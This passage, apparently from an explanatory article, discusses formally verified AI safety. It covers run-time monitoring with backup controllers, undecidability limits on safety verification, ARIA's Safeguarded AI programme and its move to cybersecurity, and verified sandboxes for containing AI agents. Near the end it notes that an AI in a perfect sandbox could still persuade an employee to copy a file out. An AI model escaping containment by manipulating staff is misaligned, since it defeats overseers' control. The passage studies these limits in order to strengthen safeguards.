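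Their third answer is monitoring. Ammann's plan checks at run time whether observations still fit the world model, and a backup controller takes over if necessary. As with ModelPlex in cars, this helps only if a safe action is still available. For example, a grid operator can disconnect the AI and return to manual control, but a backup controller cannot undo the release of a virus that has started to spread.

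The replies are convincing for grids, tanks and other systems that engineers already model well. Nobody has produced a model of diseases or societies that would meet Dickson's objection, and conservative assumptions in those areas tend to rule out nearly every action.

### Undecidability

There is also a logical objection, which applies even if the world model is perfect. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made it in 2021 with a program like this one:

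```
run program p
then do something harmful
```

Assuming p itself is harmless, the program does harm exactly when p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program p, whether p finishes. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will do harm.

The theorem rules out a verifier that always gives the right answer about *every* program. A sound verifier can instead return "not proved", and people can refuse to run whatever it doesn't prove, though this will exclude some safe systems too. The seL4 team designed one kernel with its proof in mind, so it didn't need a method that works for all kernels. In 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues made a similar argument for AI. They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems and propose building AI from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always halts.

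Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Let x record one input to an AI, its output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output complies. Hasan proves that for any sound theory T with a checkable list of axioms, and any sufficiently large n,

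```
T proves no statement of the form   "P(x) and K(x) > n"
```

If T proved such a statement, a short program could search through T's proofs until it found a proof of one, then print the x in that statement. The program would need only a fixed number of digits plus about log n to store n. For large n this total is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, but the theorem only rules out proving compliance and high complexity together. Suppose the policy requires the first digit of the output to be 1. Half of all possible outputs comply, and most of those are highly complex, yet anyone can verify compliance by reading one digit. T can't prove that the output is highly complex, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s, but a safety verifier doesn't need to prove that.

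Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each output. This works only where the claimed limit doesn't apply, because if T had no proof that an output complied, there would be none to attach. The design is still sensible, since checking one braking command against the current positions of nearby cars is much easier than proving in advance that a network will always brake correctly.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

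The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put the proposal into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and initially directed, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a *gatekeeper*, a system that would let an AI act in a safety-critical setting only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

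The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a team, to be chosen by competition, that would train AI models to use the programme's tools. It cancelled the competition and moved the money to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have rejected every applicant because he now expected the leading AI companies' models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

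The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had proved wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

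ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theoretical work as a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. By September 2026, several of the theory projects had closed and others were still running. In one of the applied projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

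In 2026 ARIA committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code used on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone then reviews the results and picks the next target. ARIA includes the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in use.

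As of early December 2026, ARIA had reported models, tools in development and new grants, but had not reported an AI system running a physical process under the kind of guarantee it first planned.

### Guarantees about infrastructure and about effects

The move to cybersecurity also changed what the guarantees cover. The ARIA call limits its claims to *pure cyber* attacks, which consist of sending bits through wires. Formal models of processors and networks can describe these attacks, so a proof can cover all of them. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or measure physical signals such as power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

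There is good evidence that such guarantees can hold in practice. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, experts attacked real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, that ran seL4 and other verified components. The components withstood the attacks.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a verified *sandbox*, an enclosure that lets it communicate only through one approved channel. A guarantee about the sandbox and a guarantee about the agent's effects would look like this:

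```
infrastructure    whatever the AI does,
                      no data leaves except through the channel

effects           whatever the AI sends through the channel,
                      the probability of serious harm stays
                      below the agreed limit
```

The infrastructure guarantee requires no model of the AI's abilities or aims. Like seL4's theorem, it covers every program that could run inside, including a malicious one. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is strongest here, because greater intelligence does not help an AI violate a property that has been correctly proved about an accurately modelled sandbox. The guarantee about effects also requires a model of whoever reads the AI's messages, because an AI in a perfect sandbox could still persuade an employee to copy a file out by hand.

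Broader research agendas give proof a smaller role than Tegmark and Omohundro do. The Singapore Consensus, which an international group of researchers published in 2025, includes verification among its methods for developing trustworthy AI, but also calls for risk assessment and for monitoring and control after deployment. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, and rules for what AI agents may access came third. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could profit from both recommendations, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The paper's example of a property to prove is that an AI can't copy data out without permission, which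 is a guarantee about infrastructure.
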